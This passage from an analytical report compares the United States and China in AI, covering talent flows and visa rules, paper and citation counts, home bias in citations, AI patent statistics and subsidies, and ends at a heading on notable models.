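Evidence on hiring in China comes from recruitment platforms, companies and official statements, none of which use LinkedIn's definitions. The careers platform Maimai reported a more than fivefold increase in new AI vacancies over the first ten months of 2025. Only part of that growth is real, because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave employers a reason to put "AI" in the titles of jobs they would once have advertised as software or product roles.

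Top AI jobs in China pay well by local standards. In February 2025 DeepSeek advertised deep-learning research jobs paying up to 110,000 yuan a month, 14 times a year, or 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000) annually. The largest American offers are far higher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These examples do not show what ordinary AI engineers earn in either country.

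Estimates of China's shortage of AI talent differ too much to be measuring the same thing. In 2020 the country's human resources ministry put the "effective" shortage at 300,000 people, while Chinese media have repeatedly quoted a figure of more than 5 million. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that China would need 6 million AI workers by 2030 and have about 2 million, leaving a gap of 4 million. Such a forecast depends on how many ordinary companies adopt AI, and assumes they will want specialists to run it. That assumption is weaker now because tools that write code have improved a great deal since 2023.

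A country can be short of AI specialists while other workers struggle to find jobs. China's unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, reached 18.9% in August 2025. Many young people therefore have an incentive to retrain for AI work, which should in time reduce shortages in junior roles more than in research.

Vacancy counts can overstate hiring because one opening can appear on several platforms and companies sometimes advertise jobs they do not fill. Platforms also earn money from recruitment and gain from reports of a boom. Comparing China with LinkedIn's 9% for the United States would require a platform to publish AI hires and all hires for two consecutive years, with fixed definitions of both. The Chinese figures are good evidence that demand rose quickly in 2025, but they are not enough to tell whether it rose faster than in the United States.

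### American rules on entry

The American rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or received money from institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organisations. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months, and the Biden administration kept the rule in force.

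Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, about a sixth to a quarter of those starting American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The effect on AI could be large because several of the universities that probably fall under the rule, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are strong in computing. The US government does not publish a list of the affected institutions, so some students at other universities may also decide not to apply.

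Part of the decline in Chinese doctoral students came before the 2020 proclamation. *Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, compared the careers of ethnically Chinese scientists with those of others. It found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups went more often to other English-speaking countries. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2020 would attribute some of this decline, and the effects of the pandemic, to the proclamation.

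Later US policy on Chinese students was less consistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August Trump spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 Chinese students in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year, down 29% from 2019–20, so most of the decline came before either statement.

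In September 2025, a proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, for an initial twelve months. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled foreign workers. Guidance issued in October exempted people already in the country who were changing status, such as graduates moving from a student visa to a job. The exemption spares many AI researchers, who often do an American doctorate first, and the fee falls mainly on companies that recruit directly from abroad. Indians received about 71% of H-1B approvals in the 2024 fiscal year and Chinese citizens about 12%, so the fee affects India much more than China.

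The fee cannot explain most of the fall in Zeki's net flow. It took effect on 21 September 2025, and the net flow had already dropped by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. At most, it affected the last few months of the 2025 figure.

Since February 2026, the government has also weighted the H-1B visa lottery by wage. Applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those at the lowest get one. The change should help senior AI engineers and hurt new graduates on ordinary salaries.

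Britta Glennon, one of the economists behind the 2024 working paper, found in an earlier study that American multinationals responded to tighter H-1B limits by hiring more people at their foreign branches, especially in China, India and Canada. If AI companies respond in the same way, restrictions on entry would lower American migration and hiring figures, but the companies would still employ many of the same people abroad.

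### Chinese visas, grants and travel limits

China created the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Unlike the ordinary work visa, it does not require an employer in China to sponsor the applicant, and it allows longer and more frequent stays. The August announcement gave no precise age or education thresholds.

The K visa applies to only a small part of China's supply of AI researchers. Chinese citizens returning from abroad do not need it, though it could help those who have taken another nationality, since China does not recognise dual citizenship. Judging by the conference data, only about one in forty leading researchers in China took a first degree abroad, so doubling that group would increase China's total by less than 3%.

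Recruitment grants matter more because they target people who left China. The Thousand Talents Programme, begun in 2008, and its branch for younger scientists paid researchers to take posts in China. After American investigators began to treat membership as a warning sign, Chinese officials stopped publicising the programme. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home.

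The best evidence on the effects of recruitment programmes concerns the one for younger scientists, and it covers science in general rather than AI. Shi, Liu and Wang (*Science*, 2023) found that its recruits were very good but, as a group, not in the top tier before they returned. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. A university grant is probably less attractive in AI than in chemistry, because leading AI companies pay more than universities and have more computing power.

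China has also made it harder for some AI staff to leave. At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would disclose confidential information or be arrested. In March The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe instructions to particular people and firms rather than a published law, so outsiders cannot count the staff affected.

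Limits such as withheld passports would raise China's net flow by reducing departures, much as recruitment grants raise it by adding arrivals. A rise in the number of researchers staying in China is therefore not enough by itself to show that working there has become more attractive.

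## Research papers and citations

Researchers in China publish more than twice as many AI papers as researchers in the United States, and their papers receive more citations in total. But American institutions still appear on more of each year's 100 most-cited papers than Chinese institutions do, though the American lead shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024.

### How a paper counts as AI

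The usual figures come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of more than 260 million publications. Stanford HAI takes the English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science and runs a topic-sorting program, the CSO Classifier, over their titles and abstracts. The program's list has 2,369 AI topics. It looks first for direct mentions of listed topics, then for words close to them in meaning, and finally removes outliers and adds broader headings.

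This method found about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, two and a half times as many as for 2013. It misses AI work in other fields, so a medical study that uses machine learning to read scans does not count unless OpenAlex also labels it computer science. It also misses papers in Chinese, which lowers China's total by an unknown amount.

Stanford HAI uses whole counting, but its published shares add up to exactly 100%, so they must be shares of all credits rather than of all papers. The proportion of papers with at least one author in China is therefore somewhat higher than China's published share, and the same is true of the United States.

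### Shares with and without the unknown papers

China's papers drew 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, and American papers drew 12.6%. The reported shares of AI papers, 17.8% for China and 7.3% for the United States, are too low because 39.3% of papers have no recorded country. Among papers with a recorded country, China's share is 29% (17.76 ÷ 60.75) and the American share is 12% (7.29 ÷ 60.75).

Press reports on the 2026 AI Index often give China's share of AI publications as 23.2%, but that is the 2023 figure from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), when only about a fifth of publications had no country recorded. A direct comparison of the two editions shows China's share falling by more than five points, but the entire fall comes from the increase in publications with no country recorded.

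| Share of AI publications | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Country unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% |
| China, as published | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| China, among known papers | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States, as published | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| United States, among known papers | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The recalculated shares are right only if papers of unknown origin divide among countries as the others do, and there is some reason to doubt that. Among Chinese papers with a known institution, the share from universities fell from 84.5% in one edition to 54.7% in the next, while the share from government institutions rose from 7.0% to 25.1%. Publishing patterns do not change that much in a year, so either OpenAlex lost the affiliations of university authors more often than those of other authors, or it now classifies institutions differently. If it lost university affiliations, China's recalculated share of 29%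 is probably too low, because universities write a larger share of China's papers than of America's.

China's lead over the United States holds despite the papers whose country is unknown. For the two countries to be level, the American share of those papers would have to be 27 points larger than the Chinese share, whereas among papers whose country is known it is 17 points smaller. Small year-to-year changes are not reliable, and the American rise from 11.6% to 12.0% could easily be an artifact of the records.

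Among papers with a known country in 2023, China had 29% of the papers and 24% of the citations, while the United States had 12% and 14%. The average American paper therefore drew about 45% more citations than the average Chinese one. The published figures for 2024, which give China 17.8% of papers and 20.6% of citations, misleadingly make Chinese papers look better cited than average. Papers without a known country attracted only 7.5% of citations in 2023, so the missing data lowers China's share of papers much more than its share of citations.

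The citation gap is larger in a more selective count. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) describes a report by an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the Chinese firm Dongbi Data, which analysed 96,961 AI papers from 2015 to 2024. American institutions had 35,117 papers with 2.28 million citations, or 65 per paper. Chinese institutions had 31,694 papers with 949,000 citations, or 30 per paper. The gap is partly because more of the older papers are American, and older papers have had longer to be cited. It is much smaller among companies, whose papers averaged 63 citations in the United States and 55 in China. Most of the American advantage in this dataset comes from universities and research institutes.

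### The course since 2017

China's share of AI papers has risen steadily since 2016. The American share stayed roughly level until 2021, then began to decline. In 2017, papers from North America and from East Asia and the Pacific received about equal shares of citations. By 2023, North America's share was 16% and that of East Asia and the Pacific was 37%. China passed Europe and the United States in citations in the late 2010s.

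Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* finds that China appeared on roughly twice the share of indexed AI papers that the United States did in 2025. Poleg and Stanford HAI both use OpenAlex, but Poleg identifies AI papers by OpenAlex's topic labels rather than Stanford HAI's classifier. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on how one defines AI, but it does not test whether OpenAlex records institutions accurately.

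China's rise in AI papers is part of a broader change in science that began long before the government's 2017 AI plan. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, cites a working paper by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao on papers in leading journals across all fields. American authors wrote 60% of these papers in 1980 and about 25% in 2022, while China's share rose from almost none to more than 35%. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), a summary of the same working paper, describes the American decline as steady. A plan for one technology cannot explain a forty-year trend across the sciences, though it may have pushed more Chinese researchers into AI.

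### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI identifies the most influential AI papers of each year by collecting the 150 most cited from OpenAlex, comparing them with Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cutting the list to 100 after a review.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China, without Hong Kong | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

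The American count fell every year. China's barely moved for three years and then rose by seven, but that rise may overstate its gain, because the 2024 list has more papers with authors in several countries. The ten leading countries and regions had 127 credits in total in 2023 and 155 in 2024. China's share of those credits went from 27% to 26%, while the American share fell from 39% to 30%. By this measure, the United States lost share mostly to places other than China, including Australia, which went from 2 papers to 14, and Hong Kong, which went from 7 to 15.

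Whether Hong Kong counts as part of China matters more each year. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, includes Hong Kong in China's total for the top 100. Whether that puts China ahead of the United States depends on how much the mainland and Hong Kong totals overlap.

The latest list is provisional because papers from 2024 have had little time to gather citations. Earlier lists changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The American count for 2022 fell from 59 to 58, and the main counts for 2023 stayed the same.

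### Conference papers and first authors

China ranked first at NeurIPS 2025 by some counts and second by another. The Economist assigned each paper to the country where its first author worked. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work. Of about 5,760 papers, 2,152 had first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States. By this count, China led for the first time.

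Another count, credited to the website Paper Copilot, puts the United States ahead with about 2,450 accepted papers to China's 2,370. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts author entries, so a paper with six authors in China adds six to the Chinese figure. By that measure, China leads by 12,046 to 9,058. The overview doesn't include the 2,450 and 2,370 totals, so they deserve less trust than the other counts.

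The totals are plausible, though, if they are whole counts, which credit a paper to every country where one of its authors works. A paper by a doctoral student in Zurich and a co-author at Google in California would count for the United States, although its first author works in Switzerland. If the totals are right, researchers in the United States contributed to at least 640 papers whose first authors work elsewhere, more than a quarter of the American total. For China, the figure is at least 218, or 9%. Researchers in the United States would then have contributed to slightly more papers than researchers in China, but led fewer.

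Paper Copilot's data are close to complete for the papers they cover. The site collects papers from OpenReview where it can and from conference websites otherwise (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025). It lists 5,275 accepted NeurIPS papers for 2025, while NeurIPS (2025) reported 5,290. The Economist's larger total probably includes papers from the conference's smaller tracks.

Counts of papers by country also differ because some authors have more than one affiliation. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS that year, found that many leading authors now hold university and company posts at the same time. If the two employers are in different countries, researchers must decide whether to credit one country or both.

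Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, analyzed more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another of the largest machine-learning conferences. A chart based on the analysis spread widely online. The results can depend heavily on the method, and the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports the results of several methods.

| Conference | What earns credit | China | United States |
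|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | First author's workplace | 2,152 | 1,810 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Each author entry | 12,046 | 9,058 |
| ICLR 2026 | Each institution on a paper, top 50 institutions only | 44% | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | One credit per paper, split among its institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |

China's 12-point lead in the viral chart disappears in the last row for two reasons. Splitting the credit for each paper removes the advantage of listing many institutions. The chart also covered only the 50 largest contributors, which favours a country whose output comes from a few very large universities. Tsinghua appeared on 332 papers, about twice as many as Stanford.

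Both ICLR rows cover mainland China only. Hong Kong had 7.7% in the top-50 count, so it surely has more than 0.2% under split credit, and adding it would put China slightly ahead again.

### Home bias in citations

Authors tend to cite work from their own country, a habit called home bias. But a large country can receive many citations from home without any bias, because many of the people who might cite its papers live there. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) tries to separate the two effects for science as a whole.

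They took 3.75 million articles from 461 leading English-language journals, published between 2000 and 2021 in 20 fields, along with the 202 million citations to them. They divided each article among countries according to its authors' addresses. Then they calculated:

Home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of the world's papers

The second term is the benchmark. If nationality did not affect citations, a country that wrote 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to every country's work, including its own.

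China received 57.2% of its citations from home, 42.3 percentage points above its benchmark of about 15%. This gap, called home bias, was 15.9 points for the United States, which received 37.1% of its citations from home. China's home bias was the largest of any country in 18 of the 20 fields. It was already 28.5 points for articles from 2000 and has grown since.

Qiu and colleagues corrected the rankings by keeping all foreign citations and reducing domestic ones to the benchmark, which amounts to multiplying a country's total by one minus its home bias. This lowers China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million and America's from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind Britain and Germany. The totals start in 2000, when China published little, so they are a weaker guide to its position today.

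The meaning of a high home share is disputed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese authors may cite colleagues and senior figures for reasons other than merit, and they find that home citations in strongly biased countries are less likely to concern the same topic as the paper they cite. But a high home share can also arise because foreigners cite Chinese work too little, and the same economists provide evidence for this. In an appendix, they find that China's home bias is about average when measured by the references Chinese authors list rather than the citations Chinese papers receive. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, a study of chemistry by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that Chinese articles received 28% fewer citations from American researchers than articles of similar quality from other countries.

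If all foreign researchers in every field undercited Chinese work by 28%, correcting for it would lower China's home share from 57% to roughly 49%. The remaining bias would be about 34 points, still more than twice the American figure.

The 15% benchmark may also be too low. It is an average over 22 years in which China's output grew very fast, and papers are cited after publication, when China's share of possible citers was larger. With a benchmark of 25%, China's bias would be 32 points, still well above America's.

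These numbers need caution when applied to AI, because the study covers journals and much of the leading AI work appears at conferences, but they are useful as a stress test. In 2023, China had 24% of AI citations to papers with a known country and the United States had 14%. Reducing those shares by 42.3% and 15.9% gives about 14% and 12%, so even a harsh correction narrows China's lead in total citations without reversing it. The effect on the top 100 is harder to judge, since a few dozen citations from its own country may be enough to move a recent paper onto the list.

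### What companies no longer publish

Companies alone wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 19 in 2022, then 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. The total including joint company-university papers also fell, from 54 in 2022 to 32 in 2023, so companies did not simply shift to publishing with universities. Stanford HAI attributes the decline to competition, which has led many company laboratories to publish less often or leave out details.

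A paper can be widely cited even if it discloses little. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is among the most-cited papers of 2023, although the company withheld the model's size and the data it used for training.

Secrecy affects the United States more than China because companies write a larger share of American papers. In 2024, companies produced 24.6% of American AI publications and 18.0% of Chinese ones. The previous edition gave 16.5% and 8.0%. The records changed so much between the two editions that only the order of the countries is reliable. Over the decade covered by the Dongbi data, American companies wrote 10,330 papers and Chinese companies wrote 5,748.

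Company secrecy cannot explain China's lead in the number of papers. If secrecy had halved the number of papers companies published in both countries, restoring the missing papers would raise the American total by about 25% and the Chinese total by 18%. China would still have 2.3 times as many papers as the United States, down from 2.4.

A decline in company papers could explain much of the American fall in the top 100. The American count fell by 12 between 2022 and 2024, and the number of papers by companies alone fell by 13. These are not necessarily the same papers, since some companies on the list are Chinese and some American losses come from universities. But if even half of the missing company papers had been American, and had displaced papers from neither country, the United States would have led China by about ten in 2024 rather than five.

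### Joint American and Chinese papers

The number of AI papers with authors in both countries roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to the 2023 edition of the AI Index. It grew only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate since 2010.

More recent evidence suggests that the number of joint US-Chinese papers is small and fairly stable. WIRED magazine used an AI coding tool to search the 5,290 NeurIPS papers of 2025 and found 141 with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a small change, and an automated search of affiliations will miss some joint work.

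Joint papers by researchers in the United States and China are too rare to explain much of the disagreement between the counts of NeurIPS papers. If researchers in the United States did join 640 or more papers led from abroad, most of those papers were led from third countries, such as Britain, Canada, Germany and South Korea. Researchers in the United States have more partners in other countries than researchers in China do, although they lead fewer papers.

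## Patents

China's lead over the United States is much wider in patents than in papers. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which 74.2% were Chinese and 12.1% American. But inventors in China patent few of their inventions abroad, and American patents receive more citations.

### From filing to grant

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in one country, usually for up to 20 years. The inventor, or more often their employer, files an application with the country's patent office, which normally publishes it after 18 months. An examiner compares the invention with earlier patents and papers to decide whether it is new and not obvious. The office then grants or refuses the patent, often years after filing.

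Anyone who wants protection in several countries has to apply in each, so one invention can lead to several patents, which databases count as one family. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses CSET's data, treats a family as granted once any office has granted one of its patents, and as an application while all its applications are pending.

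Application counts include inventions that examiners will reject, while grant counts lag behind the research and can jump when a patent office speeds up its examinations. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025 (*Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, 2026). That is over three times Stanford HAI's total for grants in 2024, partly because WIPO includes families that no office has granted yet.

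Counts of grants also disagree about the size of China's lead.

| Period | Source | How it assigns a country | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stanford HAI | Office that first granted the family | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| 2024 | NCSES | Inventor's location | 82,708 | 7,584 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | Fang and colleagues | Office that granted each patent | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
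| 2010–23 | *Owning the Intelligence* | Applicant's country | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |

The text of Stanford HAI's report gives the American total as 15,290, but only the 15,920 in its chart fits the 12.1% share.

*Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, assigns patents to countries by where the inventor lives. It leaves out foreign inventions first patented in the United States, and its American count is about half of Stanford HAI's. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) starts from the AI Index's patent data and assigns patents by the applicant's country. It credits 1,753 patents to the Cayman Islands, where several Chinese internet groups are legally based. Its ratio of Chinese to American patents is low because it includes the early 2010s, when China had few AI patents.

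*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest definition of AI. The researchers trained a language model on patents that specialists had labelled as AI or not. In a test on other labelled patents, 97.0% of the patents the model identified as AI were labelled as AI, and it found 91.3% of the AI patents in the test. The paper puts the same two scores at 40.5% and 37.5% for the US patent office's earlier program. The labelled patents were probably clearer cases than most, so the model may make more mistakes on the rest. By the model's count, about a fifth of patents granted in each country in 2023 involve AI.

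The figure for American AI patents in 2023 is probably too low. It comes from a set of 227,499 patents of all kinds, while NCSES's figures add up to about 312,000 American grants that year. If AI accounts for the same share of the missing patents, the American total would be about 66,000 and China's lead would be 2.8 to 1.

### The reversal since 2015

The American share of AI patents peaked at 42.8% in 2015, when China's was below 20%. NCSES's yearly counts of patent families show when the balance changed.

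| Year | World | Inventors in China | Inventors elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11,808 | 1,870 | 9,938 | 16% |
| 2017 | 16,006 | 3,423 | 12,583 | 21% |
| 2019 | 23,813 | 6,410 | 17,403 | 27% |
| 2021 | 47,273 | 22,608 | 24,665 | 48% |
| 2022 | 73,522 | 45,829 | 27,693 | 62% |
| 2023 | 91,811 | 63,614 | 28,197 | 69% |
| 2024 | 109,682 | 82,708 | 26,974 | 75% |

Inventors in China received 44 times as many AI patents in 2024 as in 2015, while inventors elsewhere received 2.7 times as many. China accounted for 96% of the worldwide growth in AI patents between 2021 and 2024.

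China's steepest growth in AI patents began about three years after the government's 2017 AI plan, which is roughly how long an application might take to become a patent. The plan may have helped, but China also leads in patents of every kind, with 895,488 grants across all fields in 2023, according to Fang and colleagues. By 2023 China and the United States were about equally specialised in AI, which made up 20.5% of Chinese patents and 21.2% of American ones, up from 3% and 15% in 2014.

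*Owning the Intelligence* seems to contradict this, finding that AI makes up 9% of American patents and 2% of Chinese ones. The difference comes largely from the totals used to calculate these shares. Its Chinese total is 14.7 million patents, while Fang and colleagues count 5.4 million examined "invention" patents over the same years. The rest are probably mostly utility models, a lesser kind of patent that China grants without a full examination. Its American total of 933,528 is less than half of the roughly 2.1 million patents that NCSES records for American owners. With totals of 5.4 million for China and 2.1 million for the United States, the AI share is about 4% in both countries.

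### Subsidies, targets and universities

Chinese local governments used to pay for patent applications, and some had targets for the number filed. In a January 2021 notice, the China National Intellectual Property Administration, which runs the patent system, complained that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". It also condemned "abnormal" applications, meaning those not meant to protect an innovation. China IP Law Update noted that the notice came two weeks after a US patent office report on the non-market factors behind Chinese filings.

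The notice ended subsidies for applications by June 2021, according to Xinhua's *China to cancel all patent subsidies* (2021). Local governments could still reward granted invention patents for a few years, but only up to 50% of the official fees, so a subsidy could no longer exceed the cost of a patent (AFD China, *China to end all patent subsidies*). A later notice required local governments to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2022), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists 1 January 2026 as the final end date.

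Chinese AI patent grants more than tripled between 2021 and 2024, while the subsidies were shrinking. This is only weak evidence that the subsidies had little effect, because many of those patents came from applications filed before June 2021. Generative AI provides better evidence, because most of the patent families published in 2024 and 2025 date from after the application subsidies ended. WIPO finds that Chinese publications in this field grew by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. This growth clearly did not depend on those subsidies, though other official incentives may have remained.

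Universities also add to China's total. Educational institutions were less than 3% of the world's AI patent holders from 2010 to 2023 but received 18.3% of the patents, according to *Owning the Intelligence*. Six of the twenty largest holders were Chinese universities, and none were American universities. Critics suspect that such patents are filed more to meet targets than for use in industry.

Fang and colleagues disagree, partly because 53% of private Chinese companies' patent citations are to state-owned companies and research institutions. The share could also be high because state bodies hold many of the patents available to cite.

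Another way to estimate a patent's value is to measure how the owner's share price moves, relative to the market, around the day of the grant. If Chinese companies patented only to collect subsidies, investors should take little notice. By this measure, AI patents are more valuable than other patents in both countries, though the average value is higher in the United States. The test has two weaknesses. It covers only companies listed on a stock market, so it leaves out universities. It also multiplies the price movement by the company's total value, so patents held by large technology companies look more valuable than those of smaller ones.

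### Protection in more than one country

Filing abroad costs money, so inventors tend to do it for the inventions they expect to be worth most. WIPO counts a patent family as international if at least two jurisdictions have published it. In generative AI, international families rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, but their share of all families fell from about 14% to 9%. WIPO attributes the low share partly to Chinese applicants, who file mostly at home.

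WIPO does not divide the international families by country, but its other figures imply that fewer than one in seven Chinese generative AI families published in 2025 were international. Inventors in China published more than 43,000 generative AI families in 2024 and 2025 together. The world total for 2024 was 18,862, so at least 24,000 of the Chinese families must date from 2025. The one-in-seven limit holds even if every international family published that year was Chinese.

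Patents granted in the United States show the same pattern for AI as a whole. The table lists each country's US patents beside all the AI patent families its inventors were granted anywhere.

| Inventors in | AI families granted, 2024 | AI patents granted in the US, 2024 | US patents per 100 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 82,708 | 1,998 | 2 |
| South Korea | 6,377 | 1,393 | 22 |
| Japan | 5,778 | 2,708 | 47 |
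| European Union | 3,374 | 2,114 | 63 |

Foreign inventors often receive a patent at home before an American one, and China had far fewer patent families a few years ago. Measured against its 2021 families, China's rate would be 9 American patents per 100 families, still far below the others. American inventors received 11,994 AI patents from their own office in 2024, six times as many as Chinese inventors did there, but counts at the American office favour the United States, just as counts at the Chinese office favour China.

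A patent filed only in China may still be valuable. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) suggests that Chinese researchers may be interested mainly in their domestic market, which is large enough to repay the cost of a patent. WIPO notes that applicants often file abroad later, so some recent patent families will become international.

### Generative AI

The number of generative AI patent families published worldwide doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China accounted for about three quarters of the two-year total. American inventors had 1,185 families in 2023 and more than 4,380 in 2025, a growth rate of 92% a year, and their share of the worldwide total rose from about 8% to 12%.

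One company's filings can change a country's ranking. Japan went from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, mostly because the investment and telecoms group SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 applications in 2023 that were not published until 2025. SoftBank now holds more generative AI families than any other company, ahead of China's Tencent, which has 2,702.

Patent families on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, rose from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025. Most of the applications were filed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and few had time to be granted by 2024, so any effect on grants will appear in later figures.

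### How often later patents cite them

American patents received 51.9% of the forward citations (references in later patents) to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Stanford HAI compares the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of patents, but that share covers only 2024. Totals in *Owning the Intelligence* work out to 19% of grants for the United States and 53% for China from 2010 to 2023. Based on those shares, the average American patent drew about five times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Using the 2024 shares would inflate the gap to almost eleven times.

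Part of the remaining gap comes from the age of the patents. About three quarters of the Chinese AI families granted since 2010 date from 2022 or later, compared with about a third of those from other countries. Because an AI patent usually takes two or three years to receive its first citation, many of the Chinese patents have barely had time to be cited.

Stanford HAI also tracks patents by years since publication, which largely corrects for newer patents having had less time to be cited. By that measure, 19% of American patents remain uncited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. The American share is unusually low, as the figures for Japan, Europe and South Korea are 32%, 35% and 42%.

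Differences in citation customs may explain why American patents stand out in citation counts. American applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work they know of, and tend to list many references. Inventors, like researchers, mostly cite work from their own country, so these long lists mainly raise the counts of American patents. Examiners also add references, which inventors may never have read.

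NCSES calculates the share of a country's patents that are among the 1% most cited, adjusting for age, technology and the length of reference lists. A score of 1 means that exactly 1% of the country's patents are in that group. The United States scored 2.74 for patents from 2010 and 1.73 for those from 2021, while China scored 1.36 in both years. An American patent from 2021 was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely as a Chinese one to be highly cited.

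China had many more patents, however. Its score implies roughly 300 highly cited patent families from 2021, compared with about 130 for American inventors if they had about as many families that year as in 2024. The adjustment does not remove home bias, so citations from China's many later patents may have raised its score.

Accounts also differ on which country draws more on the other. Stanford HAI finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues instead find that Chinese AI inventors depend more on American patents than the reverse. They adjust for the number of patents available to cite:

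Relative citation rate = (citations to foreign patents ÷ foreign patents available) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ domestic patents available)

Fang and colleagues measure how likely a country's patents are to cite a patent from the other country, relative to one of their own. If Chinese patents cite 200 of 1 million American patents and 800 of 2 million Chinese ones, the rate is 0.5, meaning they are half as likely to cite a given American patent as a given Chinese one. The rate is higher for Chinese AI patents than for other Chinese patents, and lower for American AI patents than for other American ones. Unadjusted citation counts may show the opposite because American filings contain more references of every kind.

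No other measure settles which patents are better. *Patent Quality* (Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2021) found that common measures of quality are generally inconsistent with one another, and that results depend on the technology and on whose point of view one takes.

### What secrecy leaves out

A patent application has to describe the invention publicly, so a company that wants to keep a method secret may prefer not to file. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025. They cover product features such as image generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models. WIPO concludes that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

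WIPO's list of the 25 largest holders of generative AI patents includes two Chinese electricity grid companies but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek. IBM was the largest holder of AI patents of all kinds from 2010 to 2023, with 9,138, more than Google and Microsoft combined. A large portfolio can reflect a company's habit of patenting as much as the strength of its AI.

Secrecy among US companies is too small a factor to explain China's lead in the number of patents. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had as many generative AI patent families as Google's parent Alphabet (1,083), the US total would rise by at most about 3,200. China led by more than 34,000 in 2024 and 2025.

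Patents are more useful for tracking how organisations apply AI. Stanford HAI's examples include a Chinese patent for a system that uses machine learning to allocate computing power among online services, and an American patent for a system that maps natural hazards. Fang and colleagues found a sharp rise in Chinese computer vision patents from 2022, which they link to uses such as surveillance, self-driving cars and factories. The two countries' patents still cover much the same technologies. *Owning the Intelligence* puts the overlap at 0.78, where 1 means an identical mix.

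## Notable AI models as a check on the other measures

American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, according to Stanford HAI. No measure of money, people or research matches that ratio of 1.7 to 1. American companies had 23 times the private investment of Chinese companies and about 8 times their capital spending, while China had more conference authors, papers and patents. In late 2026, the best American models are only some months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

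### How Epoch AI selects notable models

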